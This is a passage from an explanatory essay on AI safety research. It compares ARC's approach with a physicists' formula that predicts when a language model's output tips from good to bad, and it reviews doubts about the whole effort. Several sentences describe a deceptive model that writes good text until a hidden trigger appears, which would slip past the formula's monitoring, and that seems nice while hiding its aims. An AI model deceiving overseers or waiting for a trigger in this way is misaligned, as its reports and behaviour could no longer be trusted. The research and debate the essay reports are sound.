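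In a toy example from the paper, the lists have only two numbers: p = (0.4, −0.3), g = (0.8, 0) and b = (0.9, 0.5). The message p favors good output by 0.32 − 0.21 = 0.11, while each good output favors bad output by 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08. With T = 1, adding other messages to the conversation changes the prediction:

| Conversation so far | Value before rounding up | Good outputs before the first bad one |
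|---|---|---|
| p twice | 2.0 | 2 |
| p twice, and (0.2, 0.2) twice | 0.14 | 1 |
| p twice, and (−0.2, −0.2) twice | 3.3 | 4 |

The message (0.2, 0.2) favors bad output and brings the tipping point closer, while (−0.2, −0.2) delays it. A developer could in principle insert text that pushes the tipping point past the end of the answer.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models from OpenAI, EleutherAI and Meta, including GPT-2. The models have 124 to 410 million parameters, few enough to run offline on an ordinary phone. Excluding the control prompts, the formula was right on 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. Always predicting that bad output would start immediately would have been right on 13. The difference of three is small and could be luck. Both errors involved negation. For example, "The Earth is not flat" has numbers close to those for "flat", although it means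 the opposite.

The researchers counted a sentence as bad if it was false, off topic, harmful or garbled, a much broader category than ARC's catastrophes. They couldn't test the formula on ChatGPT because they had no access to its internal numbers. They argue that ChatGPT's pattern of harmful answers in an outside study is compatible with the formula, but this compatibility is weak evidence. The derivation also simplifies the model drastically. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), a July follow-up, leaves out the positions of words, replaces the learned matrices it displays with ones that change nothing, and uses a single effective attention head in each layer.

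ARC wants a failure rate for a whole distribution of inputs, while the physicists want a warning, during one conversation, of a kind of failure that someone has already described with examples. The physicists' formula adds very little computing to each word, so it could be useful on a phone with no other safeguards. But a deceptive model might produce good text until it saw the signal it was waiting for, and nobody would have example phrases for what came next. ARC would also compare the formula with the obvious alternative of letting the model write a few more sentences and checking them.

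### Doubts about the whole effort

Some researchers expect superintelligence later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, ARC has more than a decade, which makes its long-term bet more reasonable. Conventional methods would also have more time to improve, which perhaps makes a backup less necessary. Both researchers agree that even a 20 percent chance requires a serious plan.

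A more basic doubt is whether AI would turn against people at all. In January 2025 Gowers argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear AI had any. He now thinks better-informed people had already answered the arguments he made then. ARC's concern doesn't depend on AI having wants in the human sense. Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed how much comfort to take from the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice. ARC considers this weak evidence, because a deceptive model would seem nice too.

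The objection I find hardest to dismiss is about practice.

Christiano thinks there is a very good chance that existing safety methods could work in principle but developers will apply them badly. In that case, a mathematical theory of neural networks wouldn't address the main problem. A company that neglects cheaper precautions because it is in a race is unlikely to pay for the extra computing that ARC's methods would need.
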